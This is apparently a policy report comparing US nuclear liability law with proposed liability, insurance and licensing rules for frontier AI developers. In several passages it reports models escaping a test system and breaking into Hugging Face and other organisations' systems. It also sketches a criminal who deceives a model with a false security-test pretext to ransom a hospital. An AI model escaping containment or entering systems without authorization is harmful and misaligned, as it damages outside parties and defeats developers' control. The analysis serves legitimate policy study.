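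Illinois, New York and California have gone further, passing laws on safety audits or incident reporting by frontier developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. These laws would give a liability system some of the information it needs, but they do not require developers to prove that they could pay for a disaster.

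### Doing the license's jobs for AI

A public register could identify the liable companies if the law defined who had to join. Lawmakers have mostly based such definitions on computing power. According to Kierans and colleagues, the European Union presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate a model based on its capabilities or reach. California's threshold is ten times higher. Both thresholds will go out of date as better algorithms allow developers to train equally capable models with less computation, so a regulator would need the power to revise them.

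A threshold also treats a company just above it very differently from one just below. Nuclear rules are more gradual for reactors too small for the $500 million requirement but too big for the lowest fixed amounts. The NRC multiplies $185 by the reactor's thermal power in kilowatts, then by a factor between 1 and 2 for the population nearby. A 100,000-kilowatt reactor needs $18.5 million of cover in an unpopulated area and $37 million in a densely populated one. An AI regulator could combine computation with the number of users in the same way, although neither tracks potential harm as closely as power and population do for a reactor.

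Someone would then have to check that registered developers had insurance. Allen's paper describes how the United States and Europe kept most of the world's tankers from carrying Iranian crude in 2012 by cutting off their access to insurance. This worked because nearly all major oil terminals refuse uninsured ships. Data centers are AI's closest equivalent to oil terminals, and their operators could refuse large training runs to developers without an insurance certificate. But some of the biggest developers own their data centers, so they would be checking themselves.

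Future assessments are easier to secure because any company can use bonds, letters of credit and escrow accounts. A utility can rely on its cash flow, but a developer that spends more than it earns would have to borrow or set money aside, which would cost more.

Suspension is the hardest of these powers to replace. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, so the hypothetical company described earlier would rather pay the fine than spend about $1 billion a year on full insurance. Only a much larger penalty or the power to halt training and use would change that, but halting a widely used model would hurt its customers. Nuclear law addresses this problem by letting the NRC take over a plant after revoking its license if the public needs the plant to keep running. A government agency seems unlikely to be able to take over a frontier model at short notice.

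### A license for a run, a model or a company

In a Substack essay, aashishreddy argues that AI rules should target companies rather than things like training compute thresholds, as nuclear rules target operators rather than reactor components. But each nuclear license also ties a company to a particular reactor, so a utility with four large reactors would owe four assessments after a serious accident. Congress has had to define what counts as one reactor. Several small units on one site count as a single reactor if each produces between 100,000 and 300,000 kilowatts of electricity and together they produce no more than 1.3 million. An AI law would also have to specify whether a developer with ten versions of one model owes one assessment or ten.

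| Test | License per training run | License per model | License per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use before release | Covers it, because approval comes before training | Misses it if the license applies only at release | Covers it |
| Fine-tuning by others | Misses most of it, because fine-tuning usually takes little computation | Must define when a changed model becomes a new one | Does not reach a small company that makes the changes |
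| Openly downloadable weights | Sets conditions before anyone knows what the model can do | Can set conditions after testing and before release | Names a company to pay, but revocation cannot recall the copies |
| Foreign developers | Misses runs abroad | Can cover models sold in the US, but not downloads | Works best if the company has US business or property |

Licensing each training run would involve the regulator early, but it would have to decide before anyone could test the model. Licensing at release would leave internal use uncovered. Kierans and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods, out of regulators' sight. The agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped from a test system, so a model can harm outsiders before its developer sells it to anyone. A company license with a list of covered models would cover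 internal use and come closest to the nuclear arrangement. Each model could go on the list when training started, and the developer could update the entry after testing.

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, makes it harder to decide who needs the license. If a customer fine-tunes a model on the developer's own servers, the developer can monitor the result and could reasonably stay liable for it. Kierans and colleagues point out that nuclear operators are responsible for harm by third parties if they fail to secure their plants, and propose that AI companies also be liable for misuse of their systems. That reasoning fits a developer whose model was stolen because of poor security, but it fits less well when someone downloads a model legally and retrains it on private machines.

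Openly downloadable weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are the hardest case for any license. Nobody can retrieve every copy of a published file the way the NRC can retake a reactor's fuel, so any conditions would have to apply before publication. If the developer had to insure against everything strangers might do with the model for as long as copies circulated, insurers would probably refuse, and the license would amount to a ban on publishing the most capable models. Exempting these models would be worse, since a developer could escape the system by publishing its weights. A single charge at release, based on tests of what the model can do once someone has removed its safeguards, might be the least bad answer, though setting it would still involve guessing at years of misuse.

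A reactor inside the US is always within reach of US law, but a foreign AI developer may not be. The NRC's *§ 50.38 Ineligibility of certain applicants* dates from 1956 and bars companies under foreign ownership or control from holding a license. A newer rule, *10 C.F.R. § 53.1118*, allows some exceptions if the license would not endanger national defense or public safety. Copying the old bar for AI would be a mistake, because Americans could still use an excluded company's model over the internet and the company would contribute nothing to the insurance pool. A better rule would let foreign developers serve US customers if they kept security in the United States for their share of the payments. It would not stop a company abroad from publishing weights that Americans can download.

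### Whether channeling needs a license

Channeling leaves victims with only the developer to collect from. If the developer in the hospital example had no insurance and went bankrupt, the patients' families would receive almost nothing while the freight company kept its money. The NRC's insurance checks make this unlikely after a reactor accident. Without a similar check on AI developers, channeling could leave victims worse off than ordinary lawsuits would.

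Congress could avoid this without requiring a license by protecting other companies from liability only when the developer can pay, much as the AI LEAD Act would do for deployers. Victims could then sue another company if the developer couldn't pay. But users and suppliers would not know until after the accident whether they were protected, so they would need their own insurance, and channeling would lose much of its appeal to insurers.

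In *Duke Power*, opponents of Price-Anderson argued that its liability cap encouraged carelessness. The Supreme Court disagreed, partly because the cap did not weaken the safety review that every reactor had to pass. An AI developer with a liability cap but no license would face no such review. A license with only financial requirements would not answer the objection, because it would ensure that victims were paid up to the cap without replacing whatever caution the cap removed.

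Kierans and colleagues suggest offering the liability cap as a reward to developers whose safety practices a federal body has certified. They think Price-Anderson shows how a cap can persuade companies to adopt rigorous standards voluntarily. The precedent is weaker than they suggest, since running a reactor without a license is illegal. The reward would also attract the wrong companies. A developer with hundreds of billions of dollars to lose would value a cap, but a small one would gain little from it, because it could never pay more than it owns, and might not bother with certification.

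Stetler proposes relying on the insurance program's adjustable eligibility criteria instead of a regulator's predictions, and housing the program in an existing federal agency. The criteria could begin with things an insurer can check, such as whether the developer stores its model weights securely, and become stricter as testing improves.

Stetler's plan would replace less of the license than it appears to. If insurance is compulsory, a developer that cannot get it cannot lawfully operate, so the program or its insurers have in effect refused it a license. If uninsured developers can operate anyway, the eligibility criteria have no force. The plan therefore still needs an official who can stop an uninsured developer, and it gives private insurers influence over who may build frontier AI. Allen acknowledges the discomfort of having unelected companies set public safety standards when they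 need consider only their own losses. Insurers might also refuse a safe developer because they lack capital themselves. Combining a financial license with Stetler's criteria and a right of appeal to a public agency would probably make it clearer who is making the decision.

### Incumbents and missing standards

Opponents of licensing fear that it would protect established companies. Large developers can afford lawyers and long delays, and they may help write the standards that newcomers have to meet. The nuclear record gives this fear some support. The average wait for a construction license rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970, according to *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, a report by Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues (2026) for a nonprofit that promotes energy innovation. The caseload had grown sixfold while the staff grew by half. The second reactor at Beaver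 Valley in Pennsylvania received its construction permit in 1974 and its operating license in 1987.

Licensing caused only part of that delay. Construction costs were already rising in the 1970s, and orders for new reactors had slowed before the accident at Three Mile Island. But even the fast route that Congress created in 2024 for reactors that follow an approved design on or next to an existing nuclear site gives the NRC 25 months to decide. Developers often release new AI models within months of each other, so a two-year wait would make most models obsolete before approval.

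A financial license could be much quicker, since checking a policy and a letter of credit takes days or weeks. It would still favor big companies somewhat, because they can buy insurance on better terms, but Stetler's plan has the same weakness. A high threshold would exempt most startups. For smaller companies above it, Congress could pay the regulator's costs from general tax revenue instead of charging applicants, as Longstreth and colleagues recommend for reactors.

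The lack of measurable standards is a stronger objection to a safety license. When the NRC issues a combined license to build and run a reactor, it lists the inspections and tests the company must perform and the results it must achieve before starting the reactor. No comparable list exists for frontier models, and Allen considers auditable standards one of the main things AI insurance lacks. Aashishreddy adds that reactor designs were relatively stable and physics limited the ways they could fail, whereas AI systems change rapidly and their failures are poorly understood.

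Nuclear regulators began work before they had good standards, with mixed results. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, approved construction of the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit although its safety advisers had found too little information to conclude that it could run safely. Part of the fuel later melted, without releasing radiation. The commission also had to promote nuclear power, a conflict that Congress ended by creating the NRC. The NRC struggled with standards too. Social scientists it hired in 1982 found that staff judged plants subjectively, and in a 1994 study commissioned by utilities, 41% of surveyed plant employees reported retribution for not doing what the NRC asked. The NRC's first comprehensive system based on performance and risk began in 2000, 25 years after the agency opened.

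An AI regulator that started with a safety license would probably repeat some of this, either approving models on thin evidence or making demands it could not justify. It could start with requirements it can verify today, such as insurance, incident reports and access for inspectors. It could add safety tests once the tests can reliably distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one. Until then, the license would make developers better able to pay for a disaster but would not do much to assure Congress that they would prevent one, so Congress would have less reason to cap their liability.

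## Making one party answer for all the harm

A reactor operator can be careful and still have an accident because a valve maker skipped an inspection or a contractor wired a pump wrongly. Channeling puts the cost of those mistakes on the operator's insurance. US law still lets victims sue the valve maker, but many other countries let them sue only the operator. Trout would likewise let victims of AI harm sue only the developer.

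### How the licensee's insurance covers a valve maker

Suppose a faulty valve lets radioactive steam escape, and the plant's neighbors win $50 million from the valve's maker. The licensee's nuclear insurance pays because a "person indemnified", under the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, is the company that must carry the insurance "and any other person who may be liable for public liability". That includes the valve maker, the reactor's designer and a maintenance contractor, none of which has to buy a nuclear policy. Lawyers call this economic channeling because it moves the cost to the licensee's insurance without taking away anyone's right to sue.

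The valve maker also shares the licensee's liability cap. Section 2210, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* (2022), limits the combined liability of everyone indemnified for one accident. If the neighbors had already used up the industry's $16.3 billion, they could not collect the rest of their losses from the valve maker, however rich it was. Under the same section, a company that owns a reactor and leases it to someone else is not liable as owner unless it had actual possession and control of the plant when the accident happened.

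Public liability covers almost any legal liability for a nuclear accident, including a state's reasonable extra costs of responding to it or of evacuating people as a precaution. The U.S. Code excludes workers' compensation claims by people employed at the plant and claims arising from an act of war. For the required insurance, it also excludes damage to the plant and other property used there, since repairing a reactor could otherwise use up the money meant for its neighbors. Licensees insure their plants separately, for at least $1.06 billion per site according to Faure and Vanden Borre's *Compensating Nuclear Damage* (2008). This insurance pays to stabilize and decontaminate the reactor.

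### Federal courts and state law

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania caused "serious litigation problems", according to the Justice Department's Supreme Court brief in *El Paso Natural Gas Co. v. Neztsosie*. Congress responded in 1988 by creating the public liability action, which makes any suit over public liability a federal case, whatever law the victim relies on. The federal court for the district where the accident happened can hear the case even if the parties live in the same state or the claim is small. If a victim sues in a state court, the defendant or the NRC can ask to move the case there, and the U.S. Code requires the courts to agree.

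The chief judge of the federal court can then appoint a panel of judges to manage the cases if losses will probably exceed the primary layer or the cases would have an unusual impact on the court's work. The panel can combine similar claims, decide which ones come first, appoint specialists to hear parts of them, and write special rules to speed them up.

The court still decides liability under the law of the state where the accident occurred, unless that law conflicts with section 2210. The neighbors would therefore have to prove their case against the valve maker under, say, Pennsylvania's product liability law. Channeling only determines who pays once somebody is liable. The Act bars defenses based on fault only after an accident that the NRC formally finds severe enough.

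Both rules are designed for an accident that happens in one place. If a faulty AI model disabled hospitals in 30 states at once, no single district would be the obvious place to hear the claims. Congress could name a court in advance, as it did for nuclear accidents abroad, which go to the federal court in Washington, D.C. Choosing which law applies would be harder. If each family relied on its own state's law, a family in California could use AB 316 to stop the developer from blaming the model's autonomy, while a family elsewhere with an identical loss might not be able to. A single federal standard would treat them alike, but Congress would have to write one, which it has avoided doing for ordinary reactor accidents.

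### Countries where only the operator can be sued

Under two treaties on nuclear liability, the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, people harmed by a nuclear accident can claim compensation only from the plant's operator. The operator normally cannot recover that money from a supplier, such as a valve maker. Lawyers call this legal channeling. In exchange, victims do not have to prove fault. According to Faure and Vanden Borre, the operator must pay even for terrorist attacks, although the Paris Convention excuses it after acts of war, insurrections and, generally, exceptional natural disasters.

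The idea came from the United States, which did not adopt it at home. Mohit Abraham's *Nuclear Liability* traces it to a 1959 report by Harvard Law School and the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group. American suppliers wanted to sell in Western Europe but feared lawsuits over accidents there. The report argued that suppliers should not be liable for parts they had delivered, because they no longer controlled them. It also warned that victims might sue suppliers because suppliers had more money than operators. No other industry had excluded its suppliers from liability in this way.

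India had the opposite worry, because its reactor operators were all state-controlled companies and foreign suppliers were likely to be much richer. A 2010 law therefore let an operator that had compensated victims recover the money from a supplier whose defective equipment caused the accident. Foreign suppliers objected. In December 2025 India replaced the law with one that lets an operator recover only if its contract provides for it or if somebody meant to cause the damage. This suggests that suppliers take liability seriously when deciding where to sell, though disputes over price also delayed foreign reactors in India.

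American suppliers have the same concern about countries outside these arrangements. In the U.S. Code's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage contingent cost allocation*, Congress found that these suppliers face "potentially unlimited liability" for accidents that Price-Anderson does not cover.

### What channeling saves and what it costs

Besides protecting suppliers and sparing them duplicate insurance, channeling reduces litigation. Faure and Vanden Borre report that after Three Mile Island, one law firm represented the operator, the plant's designer and its builder. The defendants had little reason to fight over their shares of the blame because the same coverage would pay either way. The Energy Contractors Price-Anderson Group (2021) argues that this allows a more unified and efficient settlement of claims. The group represents contractors that the Act protects,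 but its point is sound. However, defendants who share a lawyer will not expose one another's mistakes, so the public may learn less about what went wrong.

The main drawback is that suppliers lose a reason to be careful. If the valve maker could remove a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of a $1 billion accident by spending $200,000 a year on better inspections, the inspections would save society an expected $1 million a year. A maker that had to pay for the accident would buy them, but one that relies on the licensee's insurance would save $200,000 a year by skipping them.

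The Harvard report's answer was that operators would buy only from the safest suppliers. That can work for reactors, because a licensee employs engineers who can test a valve, buys from a limited number of firms, and can require inspections in the contract. But the licensee must also care enough about preventing an accident to take these steps, which is less certain when insurance and a liability cap limit its own loss.

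Faure and Vanden Borre prefer the American version because it saves nearly as much litigation as legal channeling while leaving suppliers "fully exposed to liability". That overstates the difference. A supplier whose damages are covered by someone else's insurance can still be sued and get bad publicity, but it pays little, if any, of the damages. They add that the licensee's insurer might try to recover what it has paid from the supplier. If insurers could do that freely, suppliers would need their own nuclear policies again, and the saving in insurance would disappear.

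Congress has tried another way to charge suppliers. Under a 2007 law, if the United States has to contribute to an international fund after certain accidents abroad, American nuclear suppliers must repay the money. Each supplier's share depends on how much it sells and how hazardous its products are. Faure and Vanden Borre describe this as a pool like the one for reactor licensees, though it does not apply to accidents inside the United States. An AI law could similarly charge suppliers in proportion to risk without making them defendants, if someone could estimate the risk.

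### From the chip maker to the user

The freight company's agent that broke into a hospital's network would have depended on at least six parties. The table lists each one with its nearest equivalent in nuclear power.

| Party | Part in the hospital example | What it can do to prevent harm | Nearest nuclear equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Makes the processors | Very little after the sale | Supplier of a standard part |
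| Cloud host | Rents out the data center | Secure the machines and shut them down | Owner that leases out a plant |
| Developer | Trains the model and usually runs it | Train, test and monitor the model | Reactor designer and operator |
| Application builder | Turns the model into a delivery agent | Limit the agent's tools and add approval steps | Maintenance contractor, roughly |
| Deployer | The freight company, which connects the agent to its systems | Decide what the agent may reach and who supervises it | None |
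| User | The dispatcher who gives the instruction | Give careful instructions and stop the agent | None |

The comparison fails in the last two rows. Nuclear channeling mostly protects companies that supply the operator. The operator's customers buy electricity, and they can't cause a meltdown by using it carelessly. But an AI developer's customers give its product instructions, passwords and access to other companies' systems. If victims could sue only the developer, the law would also protect the customers whose decisions were most directly connected to the accident.

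Protecting chip makers from liability would do little harm, because a processor works the same way in a safe model and a dangerous one. The benefit would also be small, because chip makers and cloud hosts already sell to AI developers without such protection, whereas Congress needed channeling to persuade nuclear suppliers to take part. The remaining reasons for channeling are cheaper insurance and simpler lawsuits.

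It is harder to decide whether cloud hosts should be liable. The rule that protects an owner who leases out a reactor would not clearly protect them, because they keep physical possession of their machines and can often cut off a customer. That gives them some power to stop an accident in progress, and perhaps a duty to use that power when someone reports an accident. But they usually cannot see what a customer's model is doing, and a law requiring them to monitor it would create serious privacy problems for everyone else's data.

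Nuclear law also channels liability to the company that runs a reactor rather than the one that designed it. This distinction rarely matters for models such as Claude and ChatGPT, which are usually run by the company that trained them, but it matters when a company runs a model that another company trained. The essay *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* would hold whoever deploys a model liable for the model's actions as if the deployer had taken them itself. Anthropic would be liable for Claude even when it ran on Google's hardware, but Google would be liable for Kimi, a Chinese model, if Google ran it.

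This rule is closer to Price-Anderson than Trout's is, and it gives American victims of a foreign model a defendant they can reach. It also helps with openly downloadable models, whose developers cannot supervise the copies. Its weakness is that the company running the model may be small and may not know how the model was trained. It is also harder to decide who is liable for the freight company's agent under this rule, because the developer runs the model while the freight company runs the agent built on it.

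An AI law would also have to decide whether a developer's customers count as members of the public. If a bank's AI agent erases the bank's records, the bank is both the injured party and one of the companies that might have prevented the injury. Nuclear law handles a similar overlap by excluding damage to property at the plant. For AI, Congress could exclude a deployer's losses in the systems it connected to the agent, and leave those to its insurance and its contract with the developer. The bank's depositors could still claim.

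### An escape from a test and a crime

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability with some safeguards lowered. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026) reports that one was an unreleased model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* adds that the models breached several other outside services, though the stolen data reported by then was fairly harmless.

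Channeling liability to the developer suits this case well, because OpenAI chose the task, lowered the safeguards and built the test system, and no customer was involved. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) explains that the models got out through a flaw in another company's software, which connected the test system to the outside world. That company is the equivalent of the valve maker. Hugging Face could sue it under economic channeling, and OpenAI's insurance would pay, but under legal channeling Hugging Face could sue only OpenAI. Neither rule would weaken safety much, because OpenAI could examine the software before trusting it to contain a model trained to find such flaws.

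Hugging Face would still have to show that OpenAI was liable. Cohen and colleagues see a possible claim under the federal hacking statute because one provision covers reckless damage. But that provision also requires that somebody intentionally accessed the computer without authorization, so the problem of intent remains. The courts may not settle the question soon. eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive said the company would not take legal action for now.

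A victim also has to know whose model caused the harm. The source of a reactor accident is easy to identify, but OpenAI reportedly took nearly a week to realize that it had caused the breach. When Anthropic later disclosed that its own models had entered three organizations' systems during tests, two of the three had not noticed. Sending every claim to the developer does little for victims who cannot identify the developer, so the rule would need to come with a duty to disclose. According to Eastland, the White House's AI task force warned developers in October 2026 to disclose incidents immediately and to "remedy any and all harm".

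Suppose a criminal opens an account under a false name and tells a released model that it is helping with an authorized security test. With the model's help, the criminal locks a hospital's computers and demands a ransom. Real attackers have already tried something similar. Tech Policy Press mentions Anthropic's November 2025 disclosure that state-sponsored hackers had used its model.

The criminal is the most to blame but probably has no money that the hospital can recover, which is a good reason to seek compensation from the developer. The developer may also have had a chance to stop the attack, because it handles every request to a model on its own servers. The Paris Convention makes nuclear operators pay for sabotage on a similar basis, since they guard the plant. But a saboteur has no legitimate reason to be inside a nuclear plant, whereas thousands of legitimate security testers ask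 a model the same questions as the criminal. Blocking everyone who asks those questions would weaken hospitals' defenses.

Other parties might also have been able to prevent the harm. A reseller might have sold the criminal access without checking who was buying, or a software company might have left a known flaw unrepaired for months. Under legal channeling, neither would owe the hospital anything. The developer would pay for their carelessness as well as its own, even if the criminal could have done the same damage with a different model. The hospital would still have to prove that the model made a difference, which would be easier if the harm came from a model that had escaped from a test.

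If an AI law copied the nuclear definition word for word, the developer's insurance would cover the damages the criminal owes, because the criminal is also a "person who may be liable". That would help the hospital, but the insurer should then be able to recover the money from the criminal. The war exclusion would cause more trouble, because if the attackers worked for a foreign government, insurers might argue that the attack was an act of war, as they did after NotPetya. This is a remote possibility for a reactor in Ohio, but governments hack hospitals and power companies in peacetime. An AI law would need to specify which state-backed attacks the exclusion covers, or it could leave one of the likelier disasters uninsured.

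A developer controls nearly everything that matters in its own testing and internal use, but only part of what leads to a crime committed with a released model. Exclusive liability would therefore make more sense for harm from testing and internal use than for such crimes. The law could still hold liable a developer that missed signs of abuse a reasonable company would have caught.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

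Economists often recommend placing liability on the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm for the least money. There is a strong case that the developer is that party, because it can correct a dangerous behavior in a model once for every customer. It can also spread the cost of an accident over many customers through its prices. Trout cites several economic analyses that favor the developer, though they dealt with ordinary losses and reached no firm conclusion on whether more liability would slow the adoption of safer technology. Trout extends the argument to catastrophes, for which there is no direct evidence yet.

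The case against making the developer answer for all the harm is that it cannot see how each customer uses its AI agent. It does not know which of the freight company's passwords opens a hospital's delivery system, or whether a tired dispatcher is approving every request without reading it. Faure and Vanden Borre justify strict liability for reactor operators partly by arguing that a nuclear accident is "unilateral", meaning that only the party causing it can influence the risk. Few accidents involving a customer's AI agent fit that description, because the customer can usually influence the risk too.

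Suppose 10,000 businesses use agents built on one model, and the agents cause $100 million of harm to outsiders each year. The developer could prevent half of it by spending $10 million on better training. The businesses could prevent most of the rest by restricting what their agents can reach, at $1,000 each, or $10 million in total. Each measure costs far less than the harm it would prevent. But if only the developer can be liable, each business saves $1,000 by doing nothing, and close to $50 million of avoidable harm continues every year.

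The developer could try to fix this by contract, as a reactor licensee does with its suppliers. It could require the restrictions in its terms of service and charge careless customers more. But inspecting 10,000 businesses would cost far more than inspecting a few valve makers, and many of the businesses would accept the terms without reading them. Technical limits would probably work better. The developer could ship agents that cannot enter other companies' systems until a customer deliberately gives permission, and record who gave it. Here the developer can make its customers more careful at little cost, and liability would give it a reason to do so.

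Trout is right that more of the responsibility should move to the developer as agents become more autonomous. A dispatcher who types a sentence in the morning and reads the result at night has very little control, unlike one who approves each step. But the freight company still chooses which systems to connect, however good the model becomes. The courts have offered little guidance so far. The Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that an appeals court found in August 2026 that Amazon was unlikely to win a hacking claim against Perplexity. In that case, though, Perplexity's agents had entered Amazon customers' accounts on behalf of users. No court has yet considered how to judge intent when an AI system breaks in on its own.

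Economic channeling with a limited right of recovery is probably the best arrangement for most accidents. The developer's insurance would pay victims first, so they would not have to wait for the companies to finish arguing. The insurer could then recover some of the money from a deployer that had switched off safeguards or given an agent a plainly reckless task. AIUC's report would allow this, since its version of exclusive liability restricts only whom victims can sue.

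Deployers would then need their own insurance, which would bring back part of the duplication that channeling is supposed to remove. A cap on what the insurer can recover would keep that duplication manageable. If the cap were $10 million per deployer, the freight company could buy an ordinary business policy for that amount and would still have a reason to keep its agent out of the hospital's systems.

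## Declaring a catastrophe and waiving defenses

Even when the law makes one company responsible for all the harm, victims must still win their case. After most reactor accidents, they would have to bring an ordinary lawsuit under state law, even though people often describe Price-Anderson as a no-fault law. The licensee loses several defenses, including the argument that it was careful, only if the NRC formally declares an extraordinary nuclear occurrence (ENO).

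A similar declaration could help victims of an AI disaster, who would otherwise usually have to prove negligence. But radiation is measurable and comes from a known place, so an AI law would need other ways for officials to recognize a catastrophe and for victims to prove whose model caused it.

### The NRC's two tests

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can consider declaring an extraordinary nuclear occurrence on its own initiative or at the request of a victim, licensee or insurer. The Secretary of Energy makes the decision when Energy Department contractors are involved. Under the U.S. Code, the decision is final and no court can review it.

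The Code of Federal Regulations' *Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrences* requires an accident to pass both a radiation test and a damage test. An accident passes the radiation test if somebody outside the plant received, or could have received, a whole-body dose of more than 20 rem. (The average American receives about 0.6 rem a year from all sources.) The limit is 20 rem for bone marrow, 30 for the thyroid and 60 for the skin. An accident also passes if it contaminates at least 100 square meters of land outside the plant above set levels.

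An accident passes the damage test if the NRC makes any one of these findings:

- Within 30 days, at least five people outside the plant died or went to the hospital with clinical evidence of injury from the nuclear material.
- One person has suffered or will probably suffer at least $2.5 million of damage, or everyone together at least $5 million.
- At least 50 people have suffered or will probably suffer $5,000 or more each, and the total is at least $1 million.

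Damage includes the cost of making property usable again and the money people lose by protecting themselves from radiation. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, set the dollar thresholds in 1968. The NRC has not raised them for inflation, so this part of the damage test becomes easier to pass as prices rise.

Congress defined an extraordinary nuclear occurrence (ENO) to require both a substantial release of radiation and substantial damage. A release that hurts nobody gives rise to no claims, and Congress wanted to suspend the usual defenses only after an exceptional event. The Atomic Energy Commission expected the radiation test to be the easier one to meet. It set the limits so low that it considered an accident extremely unlikely to cause substantial damage without exceeding them.

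If the NRC lacks enough information within seven days of learning about an accident, it publishes a request for evidence. If it then makes no decision within 90 days and does not extend the deadline, the accident does not count as an ENO, so inaction favors the licensee.

### Which defenses disappear

After a declaration, the licensee and anyone else its coverage protects lose three kinds of defense:

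- They cannot argue that they were careful, or that the victim was careless or accepted the risk by living near a reactor.
- They cannot claim the immunity from lawsuits that some charities and government bodies have, which could matter if a city owns the plant.
- They cannot rely on a legal deadline if the victim sues within three years of when he or she knew, or reasonably could have known, about the injury and its cause.

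The last waiver matters most for cancer, which may appear decades after exposure. Arceneaux and colleagues explain that Congress originally limited this waiver to the first ten years after an accident. It extended the period to 20 years in 1975 and removed the limit in 1988.

Even after the waivers, the licensee can argue that a victim deliberately caused the accident or failed to take reasonable steps to limit the damage, perhaps by ignoring an evacuation order. Victims must still prove that they suffered an injury or loss, that the accident caused it, and how much it cost them. Under the U.S. Code, the waivers are terms in insurance policies and indemnity agreements, so they apply only to claims those contracts cover and only up to the liability cap. The NRC's standard contracts exclude punitive damages from the waiver of fault, so anyone seeking them must still prove misconduct.

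Without a declaration, state law sets the standard. The lack of a declaration matters less than it did when Congress created the ENO in 1966, because almost every state has since adopted strict liability, as Arceneaux and colleagues note. However, they report that most federal courts take the standard of care in these cases from federal limits on radiation doses. A victim who received less than the limit could therefore lose even if the plant could easily have prevented the exposure. A minority of courts have instead asked whether the company kept doses as low as reasonably achievable, or have applied ordinary state standards, which gives victims more grounds to argue their case.

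### Why Three Mile Island did not qualify

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island badly damaged a reactor, released radioactive material and led Pennsylvania's governor to advise some people living within five miles to leave. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission acknowledged in its *Determination* (1980) that the accident was extraordinary in the everyday sense. But it decided on April 16, 1980, that the accident was not an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence" (ENO), because the radiation outside the plant had been far too low to qualify.

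The highest dose any real person received was probably about 75 millirem (0.075 rem), less than 1/250 of the whole-body limit. The NRC's staff also calculated doses for an imaginary person who kept moving to wherever the radiation was strongest, and even those were only 1/25 to 1/4 of the limits. A separate estimate based on radiation measurements put the highest possible whole-body dose at 1/14 of the limit.

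Lawyers for local residents argued that the thyroid dose could have reached the limit for a different hypothetical person, a child who stayed directly downwind at the plant's boundary throughout the 43 days of iodine releases. The NRC replied that extreme assumptions could be used to rule out a substantial dose, but not to establish that someone had received one. It would have accepted a realistic estimate in the tens of rem. This was a reasonable reading of the rule, although the phrase "could have been" exposed gave the lawyers a basis for their argument.

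The NRC made no finding on damage. Residents were suing over mental suffering, lost business and lower property values, which are hard to estimate before a trial. The agency also doubted that Congress had meant to count losses that were not caused by a substantial release of radiation. Its staff pointed out that a worse accident could wreck a reactor and force a widespread evacuation while releasing little radiation. The two tests were based on the mistaken assumption that serious damage would almost always come with high radiation.

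The NRC also took almost nine months to reach its decision after opening the procedure in July 1979, although Congress had barred court review partly to get quick answers.

### The dispute over the thresholds

Commissioner Victor Gilinsky thought the criteria reflected an "outdated and overly relaxed view" of acceptable doses. The consumer group Public Citizen had already asked the NRC to change them in July 1979, on behalf of five people who lived near the plant. In 1985 the agency proposed three alternatives. Two would have lowered the whole-body limit from 20 rem to 5 and replaced most estimates of financial loss with effects officials could count quickly, such as the number of people evacuated or out of work. The third would have used a single test based on radiation and contamination.

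The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Criteria for an Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrence* (2000) rejected all three proposals. The agency argued that a dose of 5 rem does not normally cause symptoms of radiation sickness and that Congress had reserved the waivers for exceptional accidents. It also noted that the law requires two findings, which ruled out a single test. An official at a nuclear utility had warned that lower thresholds would raise premiums and might eventually make insurance hard to buy. James Riccio of Public Citizen responded that the group had filed its petition to help people harmed by the meltdown (Public Citizen, *21 Years Later, Government Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was Extraordinary*, 2000).

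The NRC was right about the single test, because Congress would have had to authorize it. Its argument about radiation sickness is weaker. The waivers are meant to help people whose injuries appear years later, and regulators generally assume that a dose too small to cause radiation sickness can still raise the risk of cancer.

The rule's $5 million damage threshold is not high. By 2000, payments over Three Mile Island had passed $70 million, or 14 times the threshold, mostly for evacuation costs. If those costs count, the accident would have passed the damage test. Critics therefore have a better case against the radiation test, which excludes accidents that release little radiation, even if they force a large evacuation.

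### A draft trigger for AI

Trout would waive similar defenses after a Critical AI Occurrence (CAIO) and suggests four kinds of criteria for identifying one: the financial loss, the type of technical failure, the type of threat, and the people or things affected. Trout doesn't propose thresholds or specify who would apply the criteria. The table shows a draft rule based on these criteria, with illustrative figures.

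| Question | Nuclear rule | Possible AI rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The NRC | A federal agency that can demand developers' records |
| What must have happened? | Radiation or contamination above set levels outside the plant | A frontier model escaped its developer's control, entered computers without permission, or gave substantial help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack |
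| How much harm is enough? | Five deaths or hospitalizations, or at least $5 million of damage, among other options | 50 deaths or hospitalizations, $500 million of damage, or a day without hospital care or power for a million people |
| What if officials cannot decide? | The answer is no after 90 days, unless the NRC extends the deadline | Victims can apply again when new evidence appears |

The $500 million figure matches the primary layer at a nuclear site. Copying the $5 million threshold would make little sense, because losses from a break-in at a single company could exceed it. Counting people without power or hospital care draws on the NRC's 1985 proposals and can be done before financial losses are tallied.

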